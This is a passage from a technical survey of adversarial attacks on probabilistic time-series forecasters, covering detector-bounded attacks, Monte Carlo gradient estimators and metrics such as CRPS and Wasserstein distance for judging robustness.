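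Attacks of this kind satisfy the rule of one change per time step, since a share has only one closing price on a given day. A trader can't change last month's prices, so altering all 241 prices would mean trading for almost a year. A norm also measures the cost poorly, because moving the price of a heavily traded company by 1% takes far more money than moving that of a small one by 1%, but both use the same relative budget. Changing only one day's price would also require the price to return to its former path the next day.

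An attacker who trades in the market may change future prices as well as the forecaster's inputs. If a trader's purchases push up the price, later prices may stay higher, and a forecast of higher prices may turn out to be right. In their trading experiments, Dang-Nhu and colleagues change the inputs but hold the true future prices fixed. That is appropriate for a corrupted data feed, but a test of market manipulation needs a model of how the market responds to the attacker's trades.

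In other fields, physical constraints limit what the attacker can change. Someone who switches on heaters to mislead an electricity forecaster can add consumption but can't remove other people's. *AdvDO* sets a similar limit by requiring that a real vehicle could drive each path.

### Staying below the alarm

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* replaces the norm with a detector. As each reading arrives, the detector computes a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. One simple score is

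z = (ỹ − ȳ)²/σ²

where ỹ is the reading, possibly altered, ȳ is the average of the earlier forecasts for that time and σ² is the usual variance of the forecast error. The paper also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input and reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error as the score.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, hourly data produce about 1.7 false alarms a week. A lower threshold detects smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. The paper calls an attack stealthy if it doesn't raise the alarm rate, and looks for the stealthy attack that causes the largest squared forecast error.

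A limit set by a detector has a practical meaning that ε lacks, but it isn't always stricter. The paper describes a linear forecaster in which certain growing inputs cancel out inside the encoder. For a simple example, take a filter that computes each reading minus twice the previous one. If the attacker adds 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and so on to the readings, the filter's output changes by 0.001 at the first step and by nothing afterwards, even though the perturbation soon exceeds any fixed bound on its norm. A detector that relies on this output will miss the attack, but a person looking at a plot of the readings would notice it. The size of the perturbation is therefore worth reporting even when a detector sets the limit.

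The attacked forecaster is Spacetime, a state space model, which summarises the past in a vector that it updates with linear equations. In an example on one electricity customer, it predicts 12 hours from the previous 84, with an average error of 6.5% on clean data. The white-box attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and the threshold. At each step of the search, the attacker moves a fixed distance along the gradient, then checks the detector. The search ends at the first alarm and returns the last perturbation that passed. A stronger search would continue along the boundary of what the detector allows, so this one probably underestimates the damage an attacker could do.

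Across benchmark datasets, training the forecaster on these attacks reduced its mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%. The paper also builds attacks without access to the forecaster, relying on its almost linear response to small changes in the input. These attacks caused at least 33% more error than gradient descent with a small step size. Gradient descent can fall well short of its best result when the step size is small, so the comparison doesn't show that attackers do better without gradients.

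*INTARG* measures detectability after constructing the attack, using a detector that examines how each input lies relative to its neighbours in the network's internal representation. It reports that its selective attack is harder to detect than one that perturbs every time step.

With a sampled forecaster, the operator can use the forecast as the detector and raise an alarm when a new reading falls outside the central 99% of sampled futures. But an attacker can alter that range. Suppose the forecast for hour 18 is normal with mean 2.0 kilowatts and standard deviation 0.3. The 99% range runs from about 1.2 to 2.8, so a false reading of 3.5 triggers the alarm. If an earlier perturbation has raised the standard deviation to 0.8, the upper end of the range is about 4.1, and the same false reading doesn't trigger the alarm.

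## Getting a gradient through random sampling

An attack by gradient descent adjusts the perturbation δ many times, each time in the direction that brings the expected statistic closer to its target. With a squared distance, the chain rule gives this direction:

∇(E[χ] − t)² = 2(E[χ] − t) · ∇E[χ]

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to each entry of δ. A Monte Carlo estimate supplies E[χ], so what remains is to estimate ∇E[χ].

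The problem is much older than neural forecasting. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces it through option pricing, queueing theory and reinforcement learning. Dang-Nhu and colleagues took two standard solutions from this literature. The score-function estimator differentiates the probability of each sampled future, and the reparameterization estimator differentiates the sampled future itself.

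### Differentiating the probability of a future

Let q(y | x + δ) be the density that the forecaster assigns to a future y. The score-function estimator follows in four steps:

∇E[χ(y)] = ∇ ∫ χ(y) q(y | x + δ) dy

= ∫ χ(y) ∇q(y | x + δ) dy

= ∫ χ(y) q(y | x + δ) ∇log q(y | x + δ) dy

≈ (1/L) Σₗ χ(y⁽ˡ⁾) ∇log q(y⁽ˡ⁾ | x + δ)

The first line is the expectation written as an integral. In the second, the gradient moves inside the integral and acts only on q, because the statistic of a fixed future doesn't depend on δ. (If the statistic contains a perturbed input, such as the last price in a cumulative return, the gradient also includes the average of ∇χ.) The third line follows from the identity ∇q = q∇log q, a rearrangement of the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The integral now has q as a factor again, so it is an average over futures that the forecaster can sample, and the last line estimates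 it from L sampled futures.

The density of a future is the product of its step-by-step densities, so its logarithm is a sum. When each step is normal with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ,

∇log q = Σᵢ [(ηᵢ/σᵢ) ∇μᵢ + ((ηᵢ² − 1)/σᵢ) ∇σᵢ]

In this formula the sampled values are fixed numbers, so ∇μᵢ measures how the predicted mean at step i would respond to δ if the sampled values before step i stayed the same. The code that computed the likelihood during training already does this calculation for recorded futures, so the attacker can reuse it by giving it a sampled future and differentiating with respect to the input instead of the weights.

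The estimator needs a density that the program can compute and that varies smoothly with δ. It doesn't need the derivative of the statistic χ, so a separate program, such as a trading simulator, can compute χ. Less obviously, δ must not change which futures are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution between 0 and θ. Its mean is θ/2, so the gradient of the mean is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2 because it leaves out the movement of the upper limit. Normal distributions avoid the problem because they give every value a positive density.

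### Differentiating the future itself

The reparameterization estimator starts from the noise draws. If the forecaster computes each future as y = g(δ, η), and the distribution p(η) of the noise doesn't depend on δ, then

∇E[χ(y)] = ∇ ∫ χ(g(δ, η)) p(η) dη

= ∫ ∇χ(g(δ, η)) p(η) dη

≈ (1/L) Σₗ ∇χ(g(δ, η⁽ˡ⁾))

The perturbation now appears only inside the statistic, so ordinary backpropagation can handle each sampled future separately. For a recurrent forecaster with normal outputs, the function g is the sampling loop:

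yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + ηᵢσ(hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the hidden state from which the network predicts step i. The program draws all the η first and holds them fixed. Differentiating the line above gives

∇yᵢ = ∇μ(hᵢ) + ηᵢ∇σ(hᵢ)

and the next hidden state depends on both hᵢ and yᵢ, so a change at one step carries over to all later ones. Take again the run with μ₁ = 2.0 kilowatts, σ₁ = 0.5 and η₁ = 1.2, where y₁ = 2.6. A perturbation that raises μ₁ by 0.1 and σ₁ by 0.05 changes y₁ to 2.76 in that run, and the network then reads 2.76 when it predicts the second hour. In the score-function estimator, by contrast, it would still read 2.6.

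Dang-Nhu and colleagues note that this substitution works for any output distribution that has a location and a scale, including the Laplace and logistic distributions. Mixtures, counts and latent codes need further work, and in a diffusion model the path from noise to forecast is differentiable but very long. The statistic must also be continuous, but it can have kinks. For example, the payoff of a call option has a derivative of zero on sampled paths where the option expires worthless, and the same derivative as the price on the others. Jumps do cause problems, as with the threshold statistics discussed below.

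### A two-step example

Both estimators can be worked out by hand for a forecaster with one input value and two future steps:

y₁ = ax + ση₁

y₂ = ay₁ + ση₂

With a = 1, σ = 1, x = 10 and χ = y₂, the expected value of y₂ is a²x = 10, and its gradient with respect to x is a² = 1.

The reparameterization estimate is dy₂/dx = a² = 1 on every draw. A single sampled future gives the exact gradient because the model is linear and the noise only shifts the result.

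For the score function, x enters the density only through the first step, so ∇log q = aη₁/σ = η₁. One future therefore gives the estimate

y₂η₁ = (10 + η₁ + η₂)η₁ = 10η₁ + η₁² + η₁η₂

This averages 1, the true gradient, because η₁² averages 1 and the other terms average 0. But the three terms contribute 100, 2 and 1 to the variance, which totals 103. With 50 futures, the standard error is √(103/50), or about 1.4. That is larger than the gradient, and roughly one estimate in four will have the wrong sign.

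Almost all of this noise comes from the term 10η₁, which carries no information about the gradient. The attacker can remove it by subtracting a constant β, called a baseline, from the statistic:

∇E[χ] ≈ (1/L) Σₗ (χ(y⁽ˡ⁾) − β) ∇log q(y⁽ˡ⁾ | x + δ)

This doesn't change the average, because ∇log q averages to zero: ∫ q∇log q dy = ∫ ∇q dy = ∇1 = 0. With β = 10, the estimate from one future becomes η₁² + η₁η₂.

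| Estimator | Estimate from one future | Mean | Variance | Standard error with 50 futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reparameterization | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score function | 10η₁ + η₁² + η₁η₂ | 1 | 103 | 1.4 |
| Score function, baseline 10 | η₁² + η₁η₂ | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |

To match the precision of the version with a baseline, the plain score function would need about 34 times as many futures.

### Baselines and other ways to reduce the noise

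A baseline helps more when the statistic's mean is further from zero relative to its spread. For a one-step normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ, the plain estimate of the gradient with respect to m has variance m²/σ² + 2, and a baseline of m reduces this to 2. If predicted consumption has a mean of 2.0 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance falls from about 46 to 2. If a predicted return has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance is only 2.01 even without a baseline. The score-function formula in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' paper has no baseline, which puts it at a greater disadvantage on electricity than on share returns. This affects how to interpret the gap they measured between the two estimators.

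The obvious baseline is the average of χ over the same L futures. Each future then contributes to its own baseline, which multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/L on average. At L = 50 this is a reduction of 2%, which barely matters, and averaging over the other L − 1 futures avoids it. Neither baseline necessarily minimizes the variance. The constant β that does is an average of χ that weights each future by the square of its ∇log q. Mohamed and colleagues warn that a running average of past values isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance at all.

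A baseline is the simplest control variate, a quantity with a known average that a program subtracts from a noisy estimate to cancel some of the noise. If a control variate has correlation ρ with the original estimate, subtracting the best multiple of it reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance. When χ is differentiable, a program can build the control variate from a quadratic approximation to χ.

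The attacker can also drop terms that average zero. When the statistic is consumption at hour 18, the densities for hours 19 to 24 don't affect it, so including them in ∇log q only adds noise. For a daily total, the gradient term from hour i needs to multiply only the consumption at hour i and later, because earlier consumption was fixed before the model drew the value for hour i. If the attacker keeps the unnecessary terms, the variance for a statistic that sums D terms can grow with the square of D, according to Mohamed and colleagues.

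Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators by fitting a logistic regression to 569 breast-cancer records. The reparameterization estimator had much lower variance and converged faster. With only five samples per gradient, the score-function estimator needed a step size ten times smaller to avoid diverging. When it used the quadratic approximation as a control variate, ten samples did as well as 100 without it. The task was fitting a model and involved no feedback loop, so these ratios won't carry over exactly to an attack on a forecaster.

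A feedback loop can make the reparameterization estimator noisy too. Suppose that each step's mean is the previous value and its standard deviation is a fixed fraction s of that value:

yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ(1 + sηᵢ₊₁)

The derivative of the value at hour 24 with respect to the last recorded value is then a product of 24 random factors, with mean 1 and variance (1 + s²)²⁴ − 1. The variance is about 3.3 at s = 0.25 and about 210 at s = 0.5, where averaging over 50 futures would give a standard error of about 2. Most runs would return a gradient near zero, and a few would return a very large one. Mohamed and colleagues note more generally that this estimator's variance depends on how steeply the output responds to its inputs, and can exceed that of the score-function estimator when the response is steep enough.

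Drawing more futures at each step of the search always helps, but it leaves less computing time for other steps. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared several values of L on share prices, keeping the total number of sampled futures equal. They found a trade-off between how fast the attack converged and how low its final loss was, and chose L = 50.

### Threshold statistics

Now let the statistic in the two-step example be 1[y₂ ≥ 12], so that its expected value is the probability that y₂ is at least 12. At x = 10, this probability is 7.9% and its true gradient is 0.104, so raising x by 0.1 adds about one percentage point.

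The reparameterization estimate is zero on every draw because an infinitesimal change in x leaves each sampled future on the same side of 12. Adding samples doesn't help, and the sample variance is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem. An attack that used this gradient would stay at δ = 0, and the tester might conclude that no perturbation can change the probability.

The score function works without modification because it does not differentiate χ. The estimate from one future is η₁ if y₂ reaches 12 and zero otherwise. Its average is 0.104, with a standard error of 0.059 for 50 futures.

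One remedy that allows reparameterization is to replace the jump with a smooth ramp, such as

Φ((y₂ − c)/w)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, c is the threshold and w sets the width of the ramp. This changes the problem slightly. A wide ramp gives a steady gradient of the wrong quantity, while a narrow one gives nearly the right quantity but with more noise, because only the few futures that land on the ramp contribute.

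The other remedy is to integrate out the last draw. Once y₁ is known, y₂ is normal with mean ay₁ and standard deviation σ, so the probability that it reaches c has a formula:

P(y₂ ≥ c | y₁) = Φ((ay₁ − c)/σ)

The program samples only y₁, computes this probability and differentiates it. The formula resembles the smooth ramp, but it introduces no error because the smoothing comes from the model's own noise. Mohamed and colleagues describe this general technique, called conditioning or Rao-Blackwellisation, and prove that replacing part of a random average with its exact value never increases the average's variance.

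The table compares the methods for c = 12.

| Method | Average gradient | Standard error with 50 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Reparameterization, hard threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| Reparameterization, ramp with w = 1 | 0.118 | 0.019 |
| Reparameterization, ramp with w = 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.075 |
| Reparameterization, last draw integrated out | 0.104 | 0.016 |

With the narrow ramp, reparameterization is noisier than the score function. Integrating out the last draw is best on both measures. It applies to any recurrent forecaster with normal outputs when the statistic is whether the final value crosses a level. The program runs the loop up to the last step and uses the mean and standard deviation predicted for that step.

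A limit order is harder because the price may touch the level on any of ten days. If the program integrates out only the tenth day, the result still jumps when an earlier price crosses the level, so the gradient is again wrong. One solution is to force every sampled path to stay below the level π, which here stands for the price itself. On each day the program computes the probability of staying below π, pᵢ = Φ((π − μᵢ)/σᵢ), then draws a price from the part of the bell curve below π. It can do this smoothly by drawing a uniform random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and setting ηᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢpᵢ). The average of the product p₁p₂…p₁₀ over such paths is the probability that the order doesn't execute, and every step is differentiable.

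*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) derives a more general correction for functions that are smooth within separate regions but may jump at the boundaries between them. It adds a term for the boundaries to the usual gradient, which makes the estimator unbiased. In the two-step example, this term is the entire gradient. It equals the density of y₂ at 12, which is 0.104, times the rate at which y₂ moves with x, which is 1. According to *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023), the efficient version of this correction covers only conditions that are linear in the random draws. A threshold on hour 18 of a neural forecast isn't linear in the 18 draws that lead up to it, so smoothing or integration is more practical.

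### Gradients of a conditional forecast

When the attacker conditions on a future observation z, the expected statistic is the weighted average χ̄ = Σ vₗχₗ, where χₗ is the statistic in future l. The weights are vₗ = wₗ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₗ is the probability that z holds in future l.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues obtain the reparameterization estimate by writing every χₗ and wₗ as a function of δ and the noise, then differentiating the weighted average as a whole. Expanding the result gives

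∇E[χ | z] ≈ Σₗ vₗ [∇χₗ + (χₗ − χ̄) ∇log wₗ]

The first term in the brackets is the change in the statistic within each future. The second accounts for how the perturbation makes some futures more compatible with z than others.

For the score function, the derivation runs as before but ends with ∇log q(y | x + δ, z), the gradient of the conditional density. Bayes' rule splits this density into three parts:

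log q(y | x + δ, z) = log q(z | x + δ, y) + log q(y | x + δ) − log q(z | x + δ)

The last part is the logarithm of the overall probability of z, which is an average over all futures and has no formula. Dang-Nhu and colleagues say that estimating its gradient might take another round of sampling, and they ran their conditional attack with reparameterization only. The extra round is avoidable, though. The gradient of the last part equals the conditional average of the gradients of the other two, and subtracting that average has the same effect as using χ̄ as a baseline:

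∇E[χ | z] ≈ Σₗ vₗ (χₗ − χ̄) ∇log[wₗ q(y⁽ˡ⁾ | x + δ)]

All of these quantities are available from the original L futures. Both conditional estimators divide one random sum by another, which gives them a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

A condition that either holds or doesn't causes the same problem as a threshold statistic. In the two-step example, let z be y₂ ≥ 12 and let χ be y₁. The weights are 0 or 1, so their derivatives are zero and the reparameterization estimate is 1, the derivative of y₁ without the condition. The true gradient of E[y₁ | y₂ ≥ 12] is 0.58. Raising x raises every future, but it also allows some futures with lower noise to reach 12, and the estimate ignores them. This error is harder to notice than a gradient of zero because 1 is a plausible answer. Integrating out the last draw also fixes this problem, by replacing the weight with Φ((ay₁ − 12)/σ).

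This problem doesn't arise for the exact day-ten price in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' experiment if the weights are densities, because densities vary smoothly with the perturbation. It does arise for a barrier option that depends on whether the price reaches a given level.

### Bias in the gradient of the squared loss

Even with an unbiased estimate of ∇E[χ], the gradient of (E[χ] − t)² can be wrong on average. The gradient is a product of two factors, the miss E[χ] − t and the gradient ∇E[χ], and a program will naturally estimate both from the same L futures. If gₗ is the gradient estimate from future l, the average result is

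2(E[χ] − t) · ∇E[χ] + (2/L) · Cov(χₗ, gₗ)

The covariance is there because futures with an unusually high statistic may also have unusually large gradient estimates.

For the reparameterization estimator, the extra term is the gradient of Var(χ)/L, the amount by which squaring an average of L futures overstates the loss. The effect is small when the target is far away compared with the spread, but it may not be small for share returns. An interval 0.01 wide from 10,000 futures implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 for a single sampled return. If the attack uses the same 50 futures for both factors, Var(χ)/L is about 0.0013. This is larger than the squared distance to a target 0.03 away, which is 0.0009 for a share whose forecast starts at the buy/sell threshold.

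With the score function, the bias can be much worse. In the two-step example with χ = y₂ and a target of 15, the true gradient of the squared loss is 2(10 − 15) · 1 = −10, and the extra term is 20/L. At L = 50 the average estimate is −9.6, which is close enough. At L = 1 it is +10, so the search would on average move away from the target. A baseline of 10 removes the bias and most of the variance in this example.

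Fan and Sirignano (2024), in *Machine Learning Methods for Pricing Financial Derivatives*, met the same problem when they fitted a neural model of share prices to the market prices of options. Their loss is the squared difference between each market price and an expected payoff, so it has the form of the attacker's loss with network weights in place of δ. They warn that the biased gradient may prevent convergence or lead to a poor solution. Their cure is to sample two independent batches, and use one for the miss and the other for the gradient:

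2(χ̄_A − t) · ḡ_B

where χ̄_A is the average statistic in batch A and ḡ_B is the average gradient estimate in batch B. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the estimate is unbiased for any batch size, even a single future in each.

Sampling two batches of L futures takes twice as much computation as sampling one. If computation is limited, an attacker can swap the roles of the batches and average the two results, so that every future helps estimate both the miss and the gradient. The attacker can also pair the gradient from each future with a miss computed from the other L − 1, which is also unbiased and needs no additional futures. This works for the squared distance because its gradient is proportional to the miss. With an absolute distance, the miss enters the gradient only through its sign, and the sign of a noisy average is biased however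 many batches there are.

*Robust pricing and hedging via neural SDEs* (Gierjatowicz, Sabate-Vidales and colleagues, 2020) reduces the bias in a similar fitting problem without splitting the samples. It uses a hedging strategy as a control variate, subtracting the simulated gains of a portfolio designed to track the option's payoff. This works because the bias can't exceed 2/L times the product of the standard deviations of χₗ and gₗ, so reducing either standard deviation lowers this limit.

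### Checking the gradient code

An attack that uses a wrong gradient still runs normally but finds little, so the code is worth testing before use. Mohamed and colleagues recommend checking the estimator on a problem with a known answer, and suggest starting with 10,000 samples. The two-step example can serve as this test. With 10,000 futures, the score-function estimate should fall within about 0.2 of 1, or within about 0.035 if it uses a baseline of 10. The reparameterization estimate should equal 1, apart from rounding.

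Many software libraries have one sampling function that blocks gradients and another that lets them through, and it is easy to use the wrong one. If reparameterization uses the function that blocks gradients, each sampled value becomes a constant, and the estimate for the two-step example is 0. The score-function estimator needs gradients to be blocked. If they flow through the sampled values, y₁ moves together with its mean when the program differentiates log q, so the difference y₁ − ax = ση₁ stays fixed and the estimate is again 0.

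The real forecaster has no exact answer to compare against, but the two estimators should agree for a smooth statistic with enough samples. A third check is to run the forecaster at x + h and x − h for a small h and divide the difference in χ by 2h. Both runs must use the same noise draws. In the two-step example with h = 0.01, the same draws give exactly 1, while independent draws give an estimate with a standard deviation of 100.

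Only this third check detects the false zero gradient of a threshold statistic. When both runs use the same draws and h = 0.1, a small share of futures cross the threshold between runs, and their contribution averaged over all futures is about 0.104. Because so few cross, the check needs many sampled futures. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.007.

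## Judging success when the output is a distribution

A forecast made of sampled futures can change in many ways at once, and a change that disrupts one user's plans may not affect another's. The table lists six ways to measure the damage.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the expected statistic | E[χ] with the perturbation minus E[χ] without it | Any change that leaves this average alone |
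| Share of decisions flipped | Fraction of inputs for which the user's rule gives a different answer | The size of the change and the cost of the wrong decision |
| Loss to the user | Cost of the decision under attack minus the cost of the clean one, given what later happened | Harm to users with other costs |
| Forecast error | Distance between a point forecast, such as the mean, and the recorded value | Changes in spread, and shifts that happen to bring the forecast closer to the truth |
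| CRPS | A score for the whole distribution against the recorded value | Changes in how the time steps move together |
| W1 | Least average distance that moves the clean forecast onto the attacked one | The direction of the change, and whether it affects anyone |

Suppose an attack doubles the standard deviation of a normal forecast from 1 to 2 but leaves its mean at 0. A trader who acts on the mean does nothing differently, but a shop that stocks the 90% quantile raises its order from 1.28 to 2.56.

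Counting flipped decisions captures what matters to a user with a yes-or-no rule, but the count depends on how many clean forecasts were close to the threshold. It also depends on which changes are treated as flips. To force a "sell", Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack shares labelled "buy" or "uncertain", and turning an "uncertain" into a "sell" takes a smaller shift than reversing a "buy". Separate success rates for the two groups would be more informative.

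Forecast error has a different weakness. It combines the forecaster's ordinary inaccuracy with the damage done by the attack. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated sensor faults, not attacks, but its way of reporting error also suits attacks. It gives the clean error, the error under the fault, and the ratio of the two. On road-traffic data, a naive forecaster that repeats the last 24 hours had only 21% more squared error under its worst fault. PatchTST, the most accurate network on clean data, had the second-largest proportional increase in error of the seven forecasters tested, but the naive forecaster's clean error was 2.8 times PatchTST's. A forecaster that always returns the same number would be perfectly robust by the ratio alone. A defence can also lower the absolute error but raise the ratio, as training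 on adversarial examples did on the same data.

### Scoring the whole forecast against the truth

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a forecast distribution with the single value later recorded:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z, y is the recorded value, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses the second form for sampled forecasts. In that form, the first term is the average distance from the sampled values to y, and the second lowers the score as the samples spread out. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, as *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) points out. Point and sampled forecasts can therefore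 be compared on the same scale.

If the recorded value is 0, the CRPS of N(0,1) is 0.798 − 0.564, or about 0.23. An attack that doubles the standard deviation doubles both terms, raising the score to 0.47. The error of the mean forecast is zero in both cases. But if the recorded value is 2, the same attack improves the CRPS from 1.45 to 1.20, because the wider forecast gives more probability to values that far from the mean.

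A tester therefore has to average over many recorded values. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the distribution the value comes from. The CRPS has this property, so no attack can improve the expected score of a forecast that was exactly right. But real forecasts aren't exactly right, and if the clean forecasts are too narrow, an attack that widens them a little will lower the average CRPS, which the tester may record as an improvement.

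The average also changes little under small attacks. The blog post *Proper Scoring Rules* gives the rise in expected CRPS as ∫(F − G)² dz when the clean forecast F is correct and the attacked one is G. In the example, the expected score rises from 0.56 to 0.66, or 16%, although the score for a recorded value of 0 doubles. Because the formula squares the difference between F and G, moving the mean of N(0,1) by 0.1 raises the expected score by only 0.003, about half a percent.

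With L sampled futures, the simplest estimate of the CRPS replaces both expectations with sample averages:

(1/L) Σᵢ |yᵢ − y| − (1/(2L²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The double sum includes each future's distance to itself, which is zero, so the estimate understates the forecast's spread. It is therefore too high by E|X − X′|/(2L) on average, or 0.56/L for N(0,1). The error is smaller for narrow forecasts, which is why *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that this estimate rewards overconfidence. The estimate also exaggerates the damage from an attack that widens the forecast. With ten futures, the rise in the example would average 0.29 instead of 0.23.

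Replacing 2L² with 2L(L − 1) removes the bias. *Context is Key* (2024), a forecasting benchmark, gives an equivalent formula that sorts the futures first to avoid comparing every pair. The correction assumes that the futures are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of every forecaster that samples. AgentFormer's learned sampler is designed to spread its futures apart. *GenCast* (2023), the paper that presents Google's weather model, keeps the uncorrected estimate because the model's forecasts have to reuse a limited set of estimates of the current weather as starting points. In such cases the tester should at least use the same L for the clean and attacked forecasts.

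Dang-Nhu and colleagues rejected the CRPS as requiring too much memory, and instead judged forecast quality with a related score that first sorts the statistic into a few bins. The objection is weak for a single attacked statistic, since 10,000 numbers take up less than 100 kilobytes and the program can discard them after scoring each input.

### Distance between the clean and attacked forecasts

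The Wasserstein distance W1 compares the clean forecast with the attacked one and needs no recorded value. For a single number, it is the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions, which equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions:

W1(F, G) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du = ∫ |F(z) − G(z)| dz

When both forecasts have the same number of sampled futures, the program computes W1 by sorting each set and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. Every quantile of N(0,2²) is twice the corresponding quantile of N(0,1), so W1 in the example is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, about 0.80. Shifting N(0,1) up by 0.80 gives the same W1, so the tester has to look at the quantiles to tell a shift from a change in spread.

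Yoon and colleagues chose W1 because it limits what an attacker can do with a whole family of statistics. A statistic is 1-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than its input does. Pair each clean value Y with an attacked value Y′ in any way that respects the two distributions. Then

|E[χ(Y)] − E[χ(Y′)]| ≤ E|χ(Y) − χ(Y′)| ≤ E|Y − Y′|

The first step holds because differences of opposite sign can cancel when averaged, and the second because χ is 1-Lipschitz. The left side doesn't depend on the pairing, so the tester can choose the pairing with the smallest average distance, which is W1. So the average of a 1-Lipschitz statistic can't shift by more than W1. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the average of at least one such statistic shifts by exactly W1. In the example, the average of |y| shifts by this amount, from 0.80 to 1.60.

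The payoff of a call option is 1-Lipschitz in the price ratio, so the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) between the original and attacked forecasts bounds the error in its expected payoff. A threshold statistic jumps from 0 to 1, so a small W1 does not guarantee a small error in its expected value. For example, if a forecast has a mean of 2.97 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 0.01, an attack that shifts the mean to 3.03 has a W1 of 0.06 but raises the probability of exceeding 3.0 from 0.1% to 99.9%.

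Yoon and colleagues build their definition of robustness on this distance. A forecaster is ε–η robust at an input x if a perturbation of size less than η leaves

W1(μₜ, μ′ₜ) < ε for every future step t

where μₜ and μ′ₜ are the forecast distributions for step t with and without the perturbation. Their ε limits the change in the output and their η limits the change in the input. So η plays the part of the attacker's budget, for which most attack papers write ε, and has nothing to do with the noise draws.

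For additive attacks, they apply the definition to the perturbation that moves the expected forecast furthest. Another perturbation of the same size might widen the forecast and produce a larger W1, so a tester who wants a worst-case guarantee has to require the bound for every perturbation smaller than η. In their experiments, they report the error of point forecasts instead of W1, and that error can stay the same while W1 grows.

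The definition also treats each step separately. Suppose that a forecast covers two steps, each N(0,1), and an attack changes them from independent to perfectly correlated. Each step's own distribution is unchanged, so W1 is zero at both steps and the attack doesn't affect either step's CRPS, whatever values are observed. But the standard deviation of the sum rises from 1.41 to 2, and the chance that the sum exceeds 3 rises from 1.7% to 6.7%, which would matter to an operator with a limit on total consumption.

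*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes an R package that includes the energy score, which evaluates joint forecasts by replacing the absolute values in the CRPS with distances between whole sequences. In the two-step example, the change raises the average energy score by only 7%, from 0.89 to 0.95, if the true values are independent. A tester who knows which total or maximum the user watches will learn more by computing that number for each sampled future and comparing its distribution with and without the attack. For the sum, the Wasserstein-1 distance between these two distributions is 0.47.

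### How many sampled futures a verdict needs

All of these measures are Monte Carlo estimates, and some need far more futures than others. With 100 futures, the CRPS of N(0,1) at 0 has a standard error of about 0.023, small enough to show a doubling from 0.23 to 0.47. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) found that about 500 samples give a very good approximation when the score is computed from more than 20 quantiles. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more futures. In the two-step example, about two of 100 futures exceed 3 before the attack and about seven do after it, a difference of less than two standard errors. A difference of three standard errors would take nearly 300 futures from each forecast.

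W1 is never negative, so sampling errors can't cancel out. Two independent sets of 100 draws from the same N(0,1) have an estimated W1 of about 0.18 on average, though the true distance is zero. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of draws in each set, falling to about 0.06 at 1,000 draws and 0.02 at 10,000. A tester should measure it by comparing two clean runs before interpreting the distance between a clean run and an attacked one.

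Decisions that depend on a confidence interval need particular care. The 95% confidence interval for an expected return is roughly

average ± 1.96 · s/√L

where s is the standard deviation of the return across sampled futures. The interval shows how accurately the program has computed the average, and the program can make it as narrow as it likes by drawing more futures. It doesn't show how uncertain the model is about the share price. For the share returns that Dang-Nhu and colleagues forecast, s is about 0.25, so the central 95% of the futures themselves covers a range of almost 1, or a hundred percentage points.

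A share gets the "buy" label only if the whole interval lies above the threshold τ. The table shows how often this would happen when the model's exact expected return is 0.01 or 0.03 above τ.

| Futures (L) | Half-width of the interval | "Buy" at τ + 0.01 | "Buy" at τ + 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 24% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 98% | Almost 100% |

Every row uses the same model and input. An attack that brings the expected return exactly to a target of τ + 0.03 would appear to fail 78% of the time with 100 futures and to succeed almost always with 10,000. With 1,000 futures, a share at τ + 0.01 would get different labels in two clean runs 37% of the time, so a test could report many flipped decisions without any attack.

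Labels from 10,000 futures are stable, but they don't show how likely a share is to beat τ. If returns are roughly normal, a share at τ + 0.03 has only a 55% chance of returning more than τ. A user who wants the label to reflect that risk needs a rule about the individual futures, such as buying only if at least 60% of them beat τ. A tester should use the same rule and the same L as the user does in practice, and report both.

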